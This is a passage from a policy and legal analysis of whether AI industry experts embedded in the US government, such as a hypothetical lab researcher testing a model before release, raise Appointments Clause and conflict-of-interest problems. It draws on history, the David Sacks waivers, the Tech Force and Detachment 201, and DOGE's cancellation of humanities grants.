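The researcher's case for officer status looks fairly strong on significance, because releasing an AGI system would affect far more people than closing one agency's headquarters and might be impossible to reverse. But under *Tucker*, what matters is the significance of the matters a person resolves. If the secretary can read the researcher's report and still refuse, the researcher has resolved what the tests show, but it is debatable whether she has resolved anything about the release.

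Her discretion could be very wide. Suppose the system gives dangerous answers to 7 of 1,000 test questions. It passes if she has set the limit at 10 and fails if she has set it at 5. She may also have chosen the questions and decided what counts as dangerous. If no regulation or supervisor limits those choices, she has more freedom than an official who applies a detailed rulebook. An agency could reduce her discretion by having its own staff set the limit before she runs the tests.

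Her report releases nothing, and that lack of finality weighs against treating her as an officer. *Lucia* shows that this would not be decisive, but the judges in that case had formal powers over the people who appeared before them, and she may have none.

Together, the factors probably make the researcher an employee if she only tests and advises. *Andrade* supports that result even under Chutkan's reading, because the researcher works for the secretary and does not give the secretary orders. Her position is very different from the one Musk is alleged to have held.

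Now suppose the President tells the secretary to stay out of the testing and to release or withhold the system according to what the researcher finds. Her finding would then determine the outcome in practice. She would have significant authority on the functional view, and her post would probably be continuing because the project will need a head of testing after she leaves. The department would reply that the President made the decision by adopting a rule in advance. That reply is reasonable if the President chose the pass mark, but much weaker if the researcher did.

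She would also have a stronger position than Musk on the "established by Law" question if Congress had created the agency and given its head the power to appoint people to such posts. As long as the secretary really supervised her, she would be an inferior officer, and the secretary could appoint her under that statute without a Senate vote. If she answered only to the President, the Senate would have to confirm her.

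Either appointment would satisfy the Clause, but she could still own the same $2 million in shares, and the secretary might understand the tests no better than before.

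## The case that divided loyalty is the main danger

Ethics watchdogs and some members of Congress would look first at the researcher's shares. Even if her appointment is sound, she profits if the release raises her lab's value, and she has a job there to go back to.

The objection applies even to an honest tester. With $2 million at stake, she may sincerely conclude that 7 dangerous answers in 1,000 are few enough, and neither she nor anyone else could tell whether the money had influenced her. Because such bias is so hard to prove, people who hold this view want rules that remove the financial interest or keep the person out of the decision.

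### The dollar-a-year men

Americans have argued about this since at least the First World War, when business executives came to Washington to organise war production while their companies kept paying them. Many executives took a salary of one dollar a year to get around the ban on voluntary services.

The practice returned in the Second World War. A Senate committee led by Harry Truman investigated the defence programme, and its January 1942 report criticised the dollar-a-year men. The committee argued that men on company salaries would go on seeing problems as their companies did and would tend to favour the large firms they knew, though it did not claim that most of them were corrupt. It wanted the government to pay the people in important posts and make them cut their business ties.

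Donald Nelson, a former Sears executive who had just taken charge of the War Production Board, told the committee that he could not recruit the people he needed on those terms. Many executives had mortgages and other commitments that a government salary would not cover. Truman still disliked the arrangement but agreed not to obstruct Nelson.

### Who decided at the Commerce Department

Executives working without government pay came back during the Korean War under the Defense Production Act, and they stayed after the war ended. In 1953 the Commerce Department set up the Business and Defense Services Administration, which had a separate division for each of about two dozen industries. An executive on leave from a company in the industry often ran the division, typically for about six months, while the company kept paying the executive's salary.

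Representative Emanuel Celler, a New York Democrat, investigated these divisions as chairman of the House antitrust subcommittee. The subcommittee's 1956 interim report on unpaid executives and advisory groups described a "virtual abdication of administrative responsibility" by the officials in charge of the department. The subcommittee concluded that in many instances those officials gave "automatic approval of decisions already made outside the Government".

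The officials had full legal power to refuse, so the department's decisions would have passed the test the Justice Department proposed in the DOGE cases. Celler's finding is the closest historical precedent for a decision that is governmental in form only. But it is a Democratic chairman's judgment of a Republican administration, and the subcommittee did not measure how often independent officials would have decided differently.

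Congress had already acted on some of these complaints in 1955, when it added the Defense Production Act rules that limit unpaid executives to advisory work where possible.

### An unpaid banker and the 1962 law

The Supreme Court considered divided loyalty in *United States v. Mississippi Valley Generating Co.* (1961). Adolphe Wenzell, a vice president of the First Boston investment bank, had advised the federal budget office without pay on a plan for a private power plant. His bank was an obvious candidate to arrange the plant's financing and later did so. The government cancelled the contract, and the generating company sued to recover its costs.

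The Court ruled that the government owed nothing, because Wenzell's conflict of interest made the contract unenforceable. It did not matter that he had never had the power to sign it or that the proper officials had approved it. The Court did not need to find that he was corrupt or that the public had lost money. Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that the conflict-of-interest statute was directed "not only at dishonor, but also at conduct that tempts dishonor".

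Congress rewrote the conflict-of-interest laws the next year, while Celler chaired the House Judiciary Committee. Section 208 kept the principle behind the Wenzell ruling. The new special government employee category addressed Nelson's concern by letting temporary experts keep their private careers.

### David Sacks

The clearest recent AI case is David Sacks, a venture capitalist and co-founder of Craft Ventures. President-elect Trump named him White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in December 2024. According to Fortune's *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar* (2024), he did not have to sell or publicly disclose his assets, but he would have to stay out of matters that raised a conflict. He was an unpaid special government employee and remained a partner at Craft.

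Sacks made that arrangement a condition of taking the job. In a May 2025 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, cited reports that the White House had scaled the role back because Sacks did not want to leave Craft or work for the government full time (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). Sacks said he wanted to spend half his time in Washington and half in Silicon Valley.

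According to The New York Times' *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025), he helped draft the administration's AI Action Plan and struck a deal to send 500,000 American AI chips to the United Arab Emirates. Analysts estimated that the chipmaker Nvidia could make as much as $200 billion from the sales. He also argued for letting Nvidia sell to China, and Trump agreed at a meeting in July 2025. Section 208 covers people who only advise, so the loyalty objection still applies even if Trump's approval made these the President's decisions.

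White House counsel David Warrington gave Sacks a waiver for cryptocurrency on 5 March 2025. The Lever's *Trump issues ethics waiver for his AI crypto czar* quotes it as covering "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry". That wording allowed Sacks to work on rules for the whole industry but did not extend to a contract or investigation involving one company.

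Sacks and Craft had sold more than $200 million in crypto assets, at least $85 million of which belonged to Sacks. He kept stakes in private crypto companies worth less than 3.8% of his investments. Applying the standard in section 208, Warrington found these stakes "not so substantial" as to be likely to affect his work. They could still be large in dollar terms, since 3.8% of a $1 billion portfolio would be $38 million, or 19 times the researcher's holding.

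A second waiver covered AI. The Times dates both waivers to March 2025, while Axios (2025) reported that the White House posted a memo on Sacks's AI holdings on 13 June. Sacks was selling his stakes in companies such as Meta, Amazon and xAI, and the White House said he had sold or begun to sell "over 99 percent" of holdings that might raise a conflict.

The Times counted 708 technology investments that he still held directly or through Craft, 449 of them with ties to AI. One waiver listed only 11 of those 449 as AI interests. It classed the other 438 as software or hardware companies, although they advertised AI products or services and 41 had "AI" in their names. The White House said that many of the software companies did not yet use AI in their main business "in any material way", though many probably would in future.

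Both figures could be accurate. If a software company that sells an AI feature does not count as a potential conflict, Sacks could keep stakes in hundreds of such companies and still have sold 99% of what did count. The Times also counted companies rather than dollars, and many of the stakes may be small. Nobody outside the government can check, because his public filings do not give the value of the remaining stakes or say when he sold the others.

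The value of one holding can be roughly estimated. Craft owned 7.8% of BitGo, a stake that would have been worth more than $130 million at BitGo's 2023 valuation. BitGo provides services to companies that issue stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value. Sacks promoted the GENIUS Act, a law on stablecoins, and BitGo advertised that its service fitted the new rules. Sacks's spokeswoman told the Times that the law contained no specific benefit for BitGo.

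Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called David Sacks's waivers "sham ethics waivers" in Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). She thought they lacked objective analysis and compared them to "a presidential pardon in advance". The comparison is fairly close, because a waiver lifts the criminal ban for the matters it covers.

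The White House answered that Sacks had stayed out of any matter affecting his finances until he sold the asset or received a waiver. Sacks said the job had cost him money because he sold promising investments worth hundreds of millions of dollars to take it. In a letter to the Times, his lawyers argued that Congress designed his status to bring in private-sector experts and that the newspaper had misunderstood it (TheWrap, *David Sacks Calls NYT Conflict-of-Interest ‘Hit Piece’ a ‘Willful Misunderstanding’*).

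The lawyers are right about the purpose of the category. Sacks's claim that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers is weaker. According to the crypto waiver, as Warren quotes it, the White House consulted the office but made the final decision itself. Trump had also fired the office's Senate-confirmed director a month earlier. The office may well have agreed with the waivers, but the White House did not need its agreement.

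Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser who wants the labs to pause work on superintelligence, told NPR that he objected mainly to Sacks's judgment, not his conflicts of interest. This complicates the loyalty view. Sacks might have opposed AI regulation just as strongly if he had owned no shares, in which case selling them all would have removed the suspicion without changing the policy. The Truman Committee's concern about habits of mind has the same implication, because a researcher who has thought like her colleagues for ten years will still do so after she gives up her shares.

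In September 2025 Warren, Representative Melanie Stansbury and six other members of Congress asked Sacks how many days he had worked. By then 167 business days had passed since the inauguration, so he could have stayed within the 130-day limit only if he had done no real government work on at least 37 of them. The letter, published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), cites press reports that Sacks was splitting his weeks to stay under the limit and that the White House counted only the days on which he did the job. Counting that way is lawful if the total includes days when he made a few substantial phone calls from California, but the public had no record to check.

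Sacks left the post in March 2026, more than 14 months after the inauguration. *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that an administration official confirmed that his term had ended and that he had not served the 130 days consecutively.

He now leads the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology with Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a watchdog's critical profile, counts 12 of the council's 13 members as industry executives or venture capitalists with significant AI investments. The council writes reports and recommendations, so his formal role is narrower than before. The easier waiver standard for advisory committees is also available for service on the council.

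The change of title may not have reduced his influence much. In September 2026 CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still described him as a top Trump adviser on AI. Two months later *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm* (Hashim, 2026) reported that two senior Craft executives were directors of a group that campaigns against AI regulation. Craft replied that it had no involvement with the group, as a donor or otherwise, and that its employees may join nonprofit boards in a personal capacity.

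Trump has since chosen Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate the government's AI work, according to *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (Duster, 2026). Clayton's intelligence post is full time and requires Senate confirmation.

### Comparable ties in both parties

Sacks's lawyers complained that the Times had played down similar conflicts among Democrats, and there are many examples. Huma Abedin worked for the consulting firm Teneo while she was a special government employee at Hillary Clinton's State Department. Anita Dunn, an adviser to President Biden, drew criticism for taking a salary low enough that she might avoid public financial disclosure. Eric Schmidt served on a Defense Department advisory board on innovation while he chaired Google's parent company.

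These cases come from *SGE Ethics Enforcement & Reform (SEER) Act of 2025*, Warren and Stansbury's (2025) summary of their bill to change the rules, which also includes several from Trump's first term. Keith Noreika was a special government employee while acting head of the agency that supervises national banks, so the status has not been limited to advisers. Moncef Slaoui led the government's COVID-19 vaccine programme as a contractor and so avoided employee ethics rules.

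Concerns can also arise after officials leave government. The Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (Beaty, 2026) lists people who moved between the Biden administration and the AI industry.

None of these ties proves that anyone gave biased advice. For that, a better place to look is research that compares many similar decisions.

### Do officials favour future employers?

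Patent examiners decide whether inventions deserve patents, and some later join the law firms that file applications for inventors. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that examiners granted between a tenth and a fifth more patents to the firms that later hired them than to other firms. Examiners were also more lenient towards other firms that might have hired them, especially in years when those firms were recruiting. Later inventors cited the resulting patents less often, which suggests that the examiners had let weaker applications through.

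Lawyers at the SEC, the securities regulator, mostly behaved differently. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia, Kevin Koh and Shivaram Rajgopal followed the careers of 336 of them across 284 civil cases about misleading accounts, brought between 1990 and 2007. They report that the prospect of a private job was associated with tougher enforcement on average. Law firms that defend companies against the SEC want to hire lawyers who have shown they can win such cases. However, the study found some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

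Research on banking is consistent with the SEC study. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi used a large sample of regulators' CVs and found that more regulators left for private jobs when enforcement was intense. Banks rewarding leniency would not easily explain this pattern. A more plausible explanation is that strict and complicated rules made people who understood them more valuable.

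The difference probably comes from what the next employer wants. A patent firm gains directly from a lenient examiner, and outsiders can hardly tell a generous decision from a correct one, whereas an SEC lawyer wins or loses cases in public.

The researcher is more like the patent examiner. She makes technical judgments that few people can check, and a pass benefits her lab. She also has less reason than an SEC lawyer to impress future employers by being tough, because her lab has already promised to take her back. None of these studies covered people who owned shares in the company they were judging or were on leave from it, so they don't show how large her bias would be. If anything, a $2 million holding is a more direct incentive than the hope of a job offer.

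### Proposals in Congress

The SEER Act is the most detailed reform proposed since 2025. Warren and Stansbury wrote it partly in response to DOGE, whose temporary staff could keep receiving private pay while they worked to cut agencies.

| Subject | Current rule | Under the SEER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics rules in general | Lighter for SGEs, with some limits after 60 days | Standard rules from day 61 |
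| Outside pay for government work | SGEs may accept it | Standard ban after day 130 |
| Section 208 waivers | Appointing official decides | Office of Government Ethics must also agree, except for ordinary advisory committee members |
| Work on part of a broad policy | Often outside section 208 | SGE must resolve the conflict if that part would directly and predictably affect their employer |
| Financial disclosures | Mostly confidential | Open to the public, except for junior SGEs and ordinary advisory committee members |
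| List of SGEs | No complete public list | Public database with names, days served and the reason for SGE status, except for advisory committees |

The bill would also ban some SGEs from dealing officially with agencies that regulate, investigate or buy from their companies. The ban would apply to SGEs who own or lead a company that is worth a billion dollars, holds large federal contracts or dominates its industry. In February 2025, Representative Mark Pocan proposed a blunter measure, the ELON MUSK Act, which would bar special government employees from holding federal contracts.

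The SEER Act would have a limited effect on the researcher. She could still draw her lab salary, because she works only 100 days. The ban on dealing with agencies would not apply to her, since she neither owns nor leads the lab. The important change is that the secretary would need the ethics office's agreement to waive her conflict. She would also have to stay out of a national AI strategy's chapter on licensing large models if the chapter would directly and predictably affect her lab.

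The disclosure rule would publish the researcher's confidential form, which would reveal that she owns shares in the lab but not that they are worth $2 million, so Congress would also have to change the form. The ethics office's veto would depend on the office's independence, which a President can weaken by firing its director.

### Would stricter rules keep experts away?

The main argument against these proposals is Nelson's, and it is more serious for AI than for most subjects. The people who know the most about the leading models tend to work at a few private labs, and much of their wealth is in shares they cannot easily sell. An agency that required complete separation might have to recruit people who left the labs years ago or never worked at one.

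Sacks accepted his appointment only on terms that let him stay at Craft, which shows that such rules can affect recruitment. His case does not show how many other qualified people would have taken the job without those terms. Most of the other evidence for deterrence also comes from recruiters or recruits describing what they would or would not accept. They know their own plans best, but they also have a reason to ask for easy terms.

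Without weakening section 208, Congress could make it less expensive for special government employees to cut their financial ties to industry, for example by making them eligible for certificates of divestiture. That would help someone with publicly traded shares but do little for the researcher, whose shares have not vested. The government could instead pay her more, or a lab could agree to buy out departing employees' shares at a fixed price before they start their government jobs.

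Agencies can also use an expert's knowledge without letting her judge matters in which she has a conflict of interest. The researcher could teach government staff how to test models, then recuse herself when they test her own lab's system. This works if someone else in the agency can run the tests without her. If nobody can, the secretary has to choose between using an expert with a conflict and going without one.

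## The case for putting industry experts inside government

Supporters of embedded experts think going without one is usually worse. If the researcher stays out, the secretary still has to decide whether to release the system, and the only detailed evidence may be a report from the lab that supplied the model. The lab wants a favourable answer at least as much as the researcher does. Section 208 restricts the researcher because she works for the government, but it doesn't stop the lab from arguing its case to the secretary.

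On this view, a decision is emptiest when nobody on the official's staff can interpret the evidence. An expert colleague could tell the secretary what the lab's report leaves out and which further tests to demand. The secretary would then have real alternatives to choose from, so the decision would be more fully the government's own.

### Dependence on companies

In *The AI Adoption Gap*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, Vaintrob (2025) makes a similar argument about the government's own use of AI. Without staff who can oversee suppliers and compare their products, the government could become "significantly more vulnerable to private influence". Officials might also come to rely on AI systems subtly shaped to favour a particular agenda.

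The shortage of AI expertise is uneven across government. The Defense Department accounts for 70–90% of federal AI contracts, and Vaintrob expects that parts of government with this expertise could take over work from those without it.

Adopting AI slowly now also makes a rushed adoption more likely later. After a crisis, agencies might install powerful systems with little testing, at a time when a few companies dominate the market and the government has less bargaining power. Vaintrob therefore wants the government to hire technical staff early, and people outside it to prepare "emergency teams" of experts it could borrow. But Vaintrob warns that relying more on AI could weaken the government's oversight of AI companies. Borrowed staff could add to that risk if they recommend the tools they already know.

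### A reserve for emergencies

In its November 2025 report on emergency recruitment, the Institute for Law & AI argues for borrowing experts. The report describes seven crises that could plausibly happen within two to five years. In one, hackers steal a model that can help design biological weapons and post it online. In another, power companies suspect that a foreign state has planted a hidden flaw in the AI system that defends the electricity grid, but they can't switch the system off without disrupting supply.

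The government would need specialists within days or weeks, but even its faster hiring routes routinely take three to six months. A top secret clearance can take more than a year. Many AI experts in the United States are not citizens and so can't get one.

The institute's most ambitious proposal is a national AI reserve corps. Experts would get clearances in advance, train together and serve for short periods as special government employees, with job protection like that of military reservists. The institute also proposes contracts that keep experts on call, a new authority to hire AI security specialists, and faster clearances. The White House has since taken up part of the idea. In a June 2026 national security memorandum, it told OPM to create a vetted pool of outside AI experts called the AI National Security Strategic Reserve, according to Horizon.

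The institute treats conflict-of-interest rules mainly as a barrier to recruitment, although it accepts that they serve a "vital purpose". Few people would sell their shares for a few weeks of government work. The plan has a serious gap on conflicts of interest, because the people who know a stolen model best work for the lab that built it, and that lab has a large financial interest in what the government does next. A reserve could decide in advance who may work on which lab's models and have waivers already drafted.

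### The pay gap

Pay gets more weight in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a March 2026 brief by Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump. The ordinary federal pay scale stopped at $195,200 in 2025, while the brief puts median pay for software engineers in the AI industry above $500,000. It argues that a small team of informed analysts could have foreseen AI's demand for electricity years in advance, but the government had no such team.

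They want Congress to give the US Tech Force, a recruitment programme described below, $50 million to cover a third of its members' salaries. That would be just enough for 1,000 people on $150,000 each. They also propose creating a part-time Tech Force Reserve of special government employees who would keep their private jobs, and letting agencies hire up to 20 "Highly Qualified AI Experts" outside the normal pay and hiring rules.

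The brief lists having to sell shares as one reason experts stay away, but its hiring proposals add no new protection against conflicts of interest. The omission matters most for the reserve, because companies could keep paying its members while they worked for the government.

### The US Tech Force

OPM launched the Tech Force on 15 December 2025 to bring about 1,000 technologists into federal agencies, mostly for two years. It named 29 partner companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Public Sector, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Palantir and xAI, and later added nine more, including Scale AI and Cisco. Anthropic is on neither list. The partners offer training and mentoring and can nominate their own employees.

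Most recruits are early in their careers. Agencies employ them directly and pay them between $150,000 and $200,000 a year, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers* (2025). Experienced managers from the partner companies lead the teams. These managers take leave from their companies, become full-time government employees and can return to their old jobs afterwards. They do not have to sell their shares.

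Tech Force members work too many days to be special government employees, so section 209 bans outside pay for their government work. That raised a problem for managers whose shares would keep vesting while they were in government. OPM argued that shares an employee earned in earlier years are not payment for government service.

The Justice Department accepted this argument on certain assumptions. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) considers a hypothetical employee of a large, publicly traded technology company. In December 2024, before any talk of government work, the company awarded the employee shares that vest quarterly over three years as long as the person remains employed there. The office concluded that the shares can generally keep vesting during unpaid leave for government work, because they would also vest if the employee took leave for another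 reason. It advised companies to make any discretionary share awards before choosing whom to nominate.

The legal reasoning is plausible, but it does not make the employee more independent. The Office of Legal Counsel accepted that the awards reward past work and encourage people to stay with the company, and it cited a court ruling that such awards align employees' financial incentives with the company's. The feature that makes the shares lawful under section 209 therefore also gives the employee a reason to stay loyal to the company.

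OPM told the lawyers to assume that members would stay out of any matter affecting their company. It described a typical recruit as young and relatively inexperienced, working on "discrete technology projects" at the second-highest grade of the ordinary pay scale and not making policy. But an OPM spokesperson said the opinion would probably apply mainly to the 100 or more managers from partner companies, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026). Experienced managers fit that description poorly and are likely to own more shares.

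Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, told Nextgov/FCW that advising on AI while owning AI stock would have been "a no-go" there. He thought members' duties would probably have to be clearer before anyone could judge how easily they could recuse themselves.

The researcher would gain little from the opinion. Her lab is not publicly traded, and the opinion does not address the special problems of start-up shares. Even if the same reasoning applied to her shares, she would have to stay out of the release decision. She could modernise another agency's software, but the secretary wants her for her knowledge of the lab's models.

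By 17 November 2026, about 500 engineers had started work, half the original goal, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Only 10 had started by May and about 60 by June. FedScoop does not say how many of the 500 are new recruits and how many are managers on leave.

Unwillingness to serve does not seem to have been the main obstacle for junior staff. Salvador and colleagues report more than 35,000 expressions of interest in the first month. Officials have blamed the delays on slow onboarding and the rules that give military veterans priority in federal hiring. Senior managers would be a better test of whether ethics rules keep experts away, because they have more shares to lose.

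Critics also question how the shortage arose, since more than 20,000 technologists had left the government the year before under pressure from the same administration. Keeping some of them would have preserved expertise without creating ties to a current private employer, though few would have known how the newest AI models work.

The programme's structure may also limit how much other officials learn from it, because its teams report directly to agency heads or their delegates. *US Tech Force*, a later analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, warns that the teams could become insular and suggests sending some civil servants to work at the partner companies in return. It also proposes letting members who finish their terms apply for permanent federal jobs without competing against the public. Both ideas would help the government keep some of the knowledge when the managers return to their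 companies.

### Detachment 201

The Army has tried a part-time version with more senior people. In June 2025 it created Detachment 201, a Reserve unit that the U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) describes as a way to recruit technology executives as senior advisers. The first four recruits were Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir; Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer of Meta; Kevin Weil, then chief product officer of OpenAI; and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising Thinking Machines Lab.

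A year later the Army added Dane Knecht of Cloudflare, Sam Pullara of the investment firm Sutter Hill Ventures, and Serkan Piantino, a co-founder of Facebook's AI research arm.

All seven became lieutenant colonels, the highest rank the Army could give them without Senate confirmation. According to the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026), the first group's advice influenced work on munitions supply chains, investment in the Army's own factories and depots, autonomous systems and defences against drones. The Army has published few details, so it is hard to tell how much of this would have happened without the group's advice.

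Accounts of the conflict-of-interest rules differ. *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (Military.com, 2025) reported that the first four executives would not withdraw from business dealings with the Defense Department. An Army spokesman said at the time that they would not make purchasing decisions. In June 2026 another spokesman told DefenseScoop that members must stay out of any matter affecting their financial interests (*Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201*, 2026). Members file confidential financial disclosures, take annual ethics training and may not help choose suppliers. Lawyers review each task before members start it.

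Both accounts could be true if the first refers to the executives' civilian jobs. An officer can take no part in a contract while in uniform and still work on it for the company. Sections 203 and 205 generally allow this for a special government employee with few days of service.

Members will usually be special government employees when they train. The U.S. Code gives that status to Reserve officers who have no other federal job while they are "on active duty solely for training". Those who volunteer for more than 130 days of extended active duty come under the regular conflict rules. The Office of Government Ethics' *U.S. v. Baird, 29 F.3d 647 (D.C. Cir. 1994)* summarises an appeals court ruling that applied the 130-day limit to a Reserve officer in this way. A member on a shorter period of active duty for another purpose would probably still meet the general definition of a special government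 employee.

Sankar's position shows how strict recusal can limit the government's use of the experts it recruits. Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, told DefenseScoop that Sankar could not deal with AI programmes as a reservist but had been "very helpful on talent management". The rule protects the Army from a serious conflict, since Sankar is technology chief of Palantir, which has a $759 million Army contract for AI development. But it also prevents the Army from consulting him about AI programmes.

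### Borrowing experts or hiring them outright

The government could avoid much of this difficulty by hiring people who leave their companies. Britain's AI Security Institute, which began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, has relied mainly on direct hiring. Geoffrey Irving, who became its chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who became its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI. The institute has advertised technical jobs at up to £145,000 a year, which is high for the British civil service but far below what leading labs pay.

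The American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), began as the US AI Safety Institute. It also hired from the field, appointing Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had founded a nonprofit research group, as head of AI safety in 2024. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Government employees can therefore do much of the researcher's job without being on leave from a lab.

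But both institutes have relied on companies to volunteer early access, and neither could block a release. CAISI's position has also become less certain. The 2026 executive order put the National Security Agency in charge of designating covered frontier models and gave the agency that houses CAISI only a consulting role. Horizon reports that some of CAISI's evaluation work may move elsewhere. Salvador and colleagues want Congress to authorise the centre by statute, which would make it harder for a later administration to close or redirect it.

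The Institute for Law & AI argues that permanent hiring alone can't meet the government's need for experts, because hundreds of specialists on competitive salaries would cost too much and people who leave the AI labs gradually lose touch with the newest systems. It describes the government's existing teams, including CAISI, as typically small and overextended. These are good reasons to borrow experts for an emergency or an unusual problem, but weaker reasons to borrow the head of a continuing test programme, because an agency can plan for that job and pay one person well.

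A small permanent team could also make better use of borrowed experts. It could choose their tasks, check a sample of their results and keep the tests running after they leave.

### Assumptions without bad faith

Even an embedded expert who isn't trying to help her employer may bring its assumptions with her. Suppose the researcher's lab protects its models with filters that block dangerous requests. She may test those filters thoroughly and never ask what would happen if someone stole the model and removed them. This would be an honest oversight, because testing at her lab focused on the filters. Her colleagues at the agency won't notice it if none of them knows the subject.

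An agency could mix staff from rival companies, and the Tech Force has enough partners to supply such a team. Someone from a lab that worries more about theft might spot the gap at once. But people from rival labs can share assumptions, such as the belief that a company should release a model once it has reasonable safeguards. Mixing rivals also creates a new conflict of interest, because a tester may see a competitor's secrets and the tester's own company may gain if the competitor's model fails.

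Another safeguard is to limit embedded staff to analysis and leave decisions to officials. The Army says it does this with purchasing, and OPM gave the Justice Department similar assurances. The boundary may be hard to keep. *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation* (Tucker, 2026) quotes an announcement offering young recruits to the Pentagon's "War Force" access to "policymaking and national-scale impact". The limit also does not solve the problem of the filters, because the researcher was doing analysis when she left out the question of theft. An official would have to help choose the questions before she began.

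The strictest proposal is that experts resign from their companies first. Cynthia Brown, an ethics lawyer at the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, told Nextgov/FCW that if the government wants such people it should "let them leave their job". Resigning ends the salary and any promise of a job to go back to, but not the habits of mind that worried the Truman Committee. Requiring it would also put off some recruits. Irving and Leung left senior jobs at labs to work for the British government, but two appointments in Britain can't show how many Americans would do the same.

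Permanent staff can partly offset the problems that resignation does not fix. They can ask the researcher why every test assumes that the filters are still in place, even if they know less than she does.

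## Who made the decisions at DOGE, and can it be proved?

Judges who disagree about the Appointments Clause still need to know who made a decision, and in the DOGE cases that has been hard to establish. Many of the best-known claims about DOGE are allegations in complaints that no court has tested. Sworn testimony is stronger evidence, because a witness can face prosecution for lying. A court's finding carries the most weight when both sides have had a chance to gather evidence. Of the main disputes, only the one over cancelled humanities grants has produced such a finding.

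### The humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) pays for work in subjects such as history, literature and philosophy. In early April 2025, grantees received notices cancelling more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), other associations and several writers sued in New York.

In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Colleen McMahon found that DOGE officials had "exercised decisive authority" over the choice and cancellation of grants, although no statute gave them any authority. She ruled without a trial because she considered the important facts undisputed.

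Congress gave the NEH's chair, whom the Senate must confirm, the power to award these grants. A council of mostly private citizens normally reviews applications first. The acting chair in early 2025 was Michael McDonald, a long-serving career employee whom Trump had chosen for the role, according to Washington Technology's *Inside DOGE’s early days of pressure campaigns, rule breaking and ‘chaos’* (2026).

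NEH staff began their own review after Trump ordered agencies to end grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). They rated each grant from the Biden years by how closely it related to DEI and similar subjects. McDonald testified that the aim was to identify grants for possible cancellation.

On 12 March two DOGE staff members, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders. Both were GSA employees in their twenties, and they testified that they had never previously worked in government or managed grants. Before the meeting Fox had searched grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "melting pot", and sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". Later that day Cavanaugh sent McDonald a list of 1,295 grants with about $322 million still unspent.

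Fox then looked for reasons to cancel grants that NEH staff had rated as unrelated to DEI. He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description and asked whether the grant related "at all to DEI", without defining the term. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox did not read the grant applications.

This testimony shows who chose the grants, but those choices could still have been advice. An email from McDonald to Fox, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), is better evidence that DOGE decided. McDonald wrote that "as you've made clear, it's your decision" whether to stop funding the projects on the list. According to The Advocate, the plaintiffs said in a court filing that McDonald had warned that many cancellations had "no justification". They also said that Fox had sent the notices himself from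 an unofficial Microsoft email address.

The notices terminating the humanities grants carried the NEH chair's signature, but DOGE had drafted and sent them, according to the ruling as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*. The NEH's chief information officer told Dartmouth College that month that the agency's staff did not know what was happening.

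The government argued that everyone involved was lawfully carrying out the President's orders, and some evidence supports this. NEH staff had started looking for grants to cancel before Fox and Cavanaugh arrived. McDonald testified that the objective was to "start afresh" with "a clean slate", so he may have agreed with most of the result. But McDonald's email left the decision to Fox, while Trump's order of 26 February 2025 had left it to agency heads, who were to review grants "in consultation with" their DOGE team leads.

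McMahon concluded that DOGE, "not the NEH Chairperson or anyone else at NEH", had carried out the cancellations (quoted in Reader Supported News, *Judge Rules DOGE’s Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional*). This is the best-supported finding so far that DOGE staff made a decision rather than merely advising on it.

McMahon's ruling does not settle the constitutional question of whether Fox or Cavanaugh was an officer, because she relied on the lack of statutory authority and on violations of the First Amendment and of equal protection, not on the Appointments Clause. Part of the ruling is also surprisingly broad. She declared that DOGE officials had no statutory authority to "identify, select, or direct" the cancellations, according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal judge ruled DOGE grant cuts violated First and Fifth Amendments*. Read literally, that would stop DOGE staff from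 even suggesting a grant to cancel, which is ordinary work for an adviser.

### The closure of USAID

At USAID, the open question is still who closed the headquarters and the website.

The most famous evidence is Musk's post of 3 February 2025: "We spent the weekend feeding USAID into the wood chipper." The post is a public claim of responsibility, but Musk was not under oath, and "we" could also include USAID officials who had the power to order closures.

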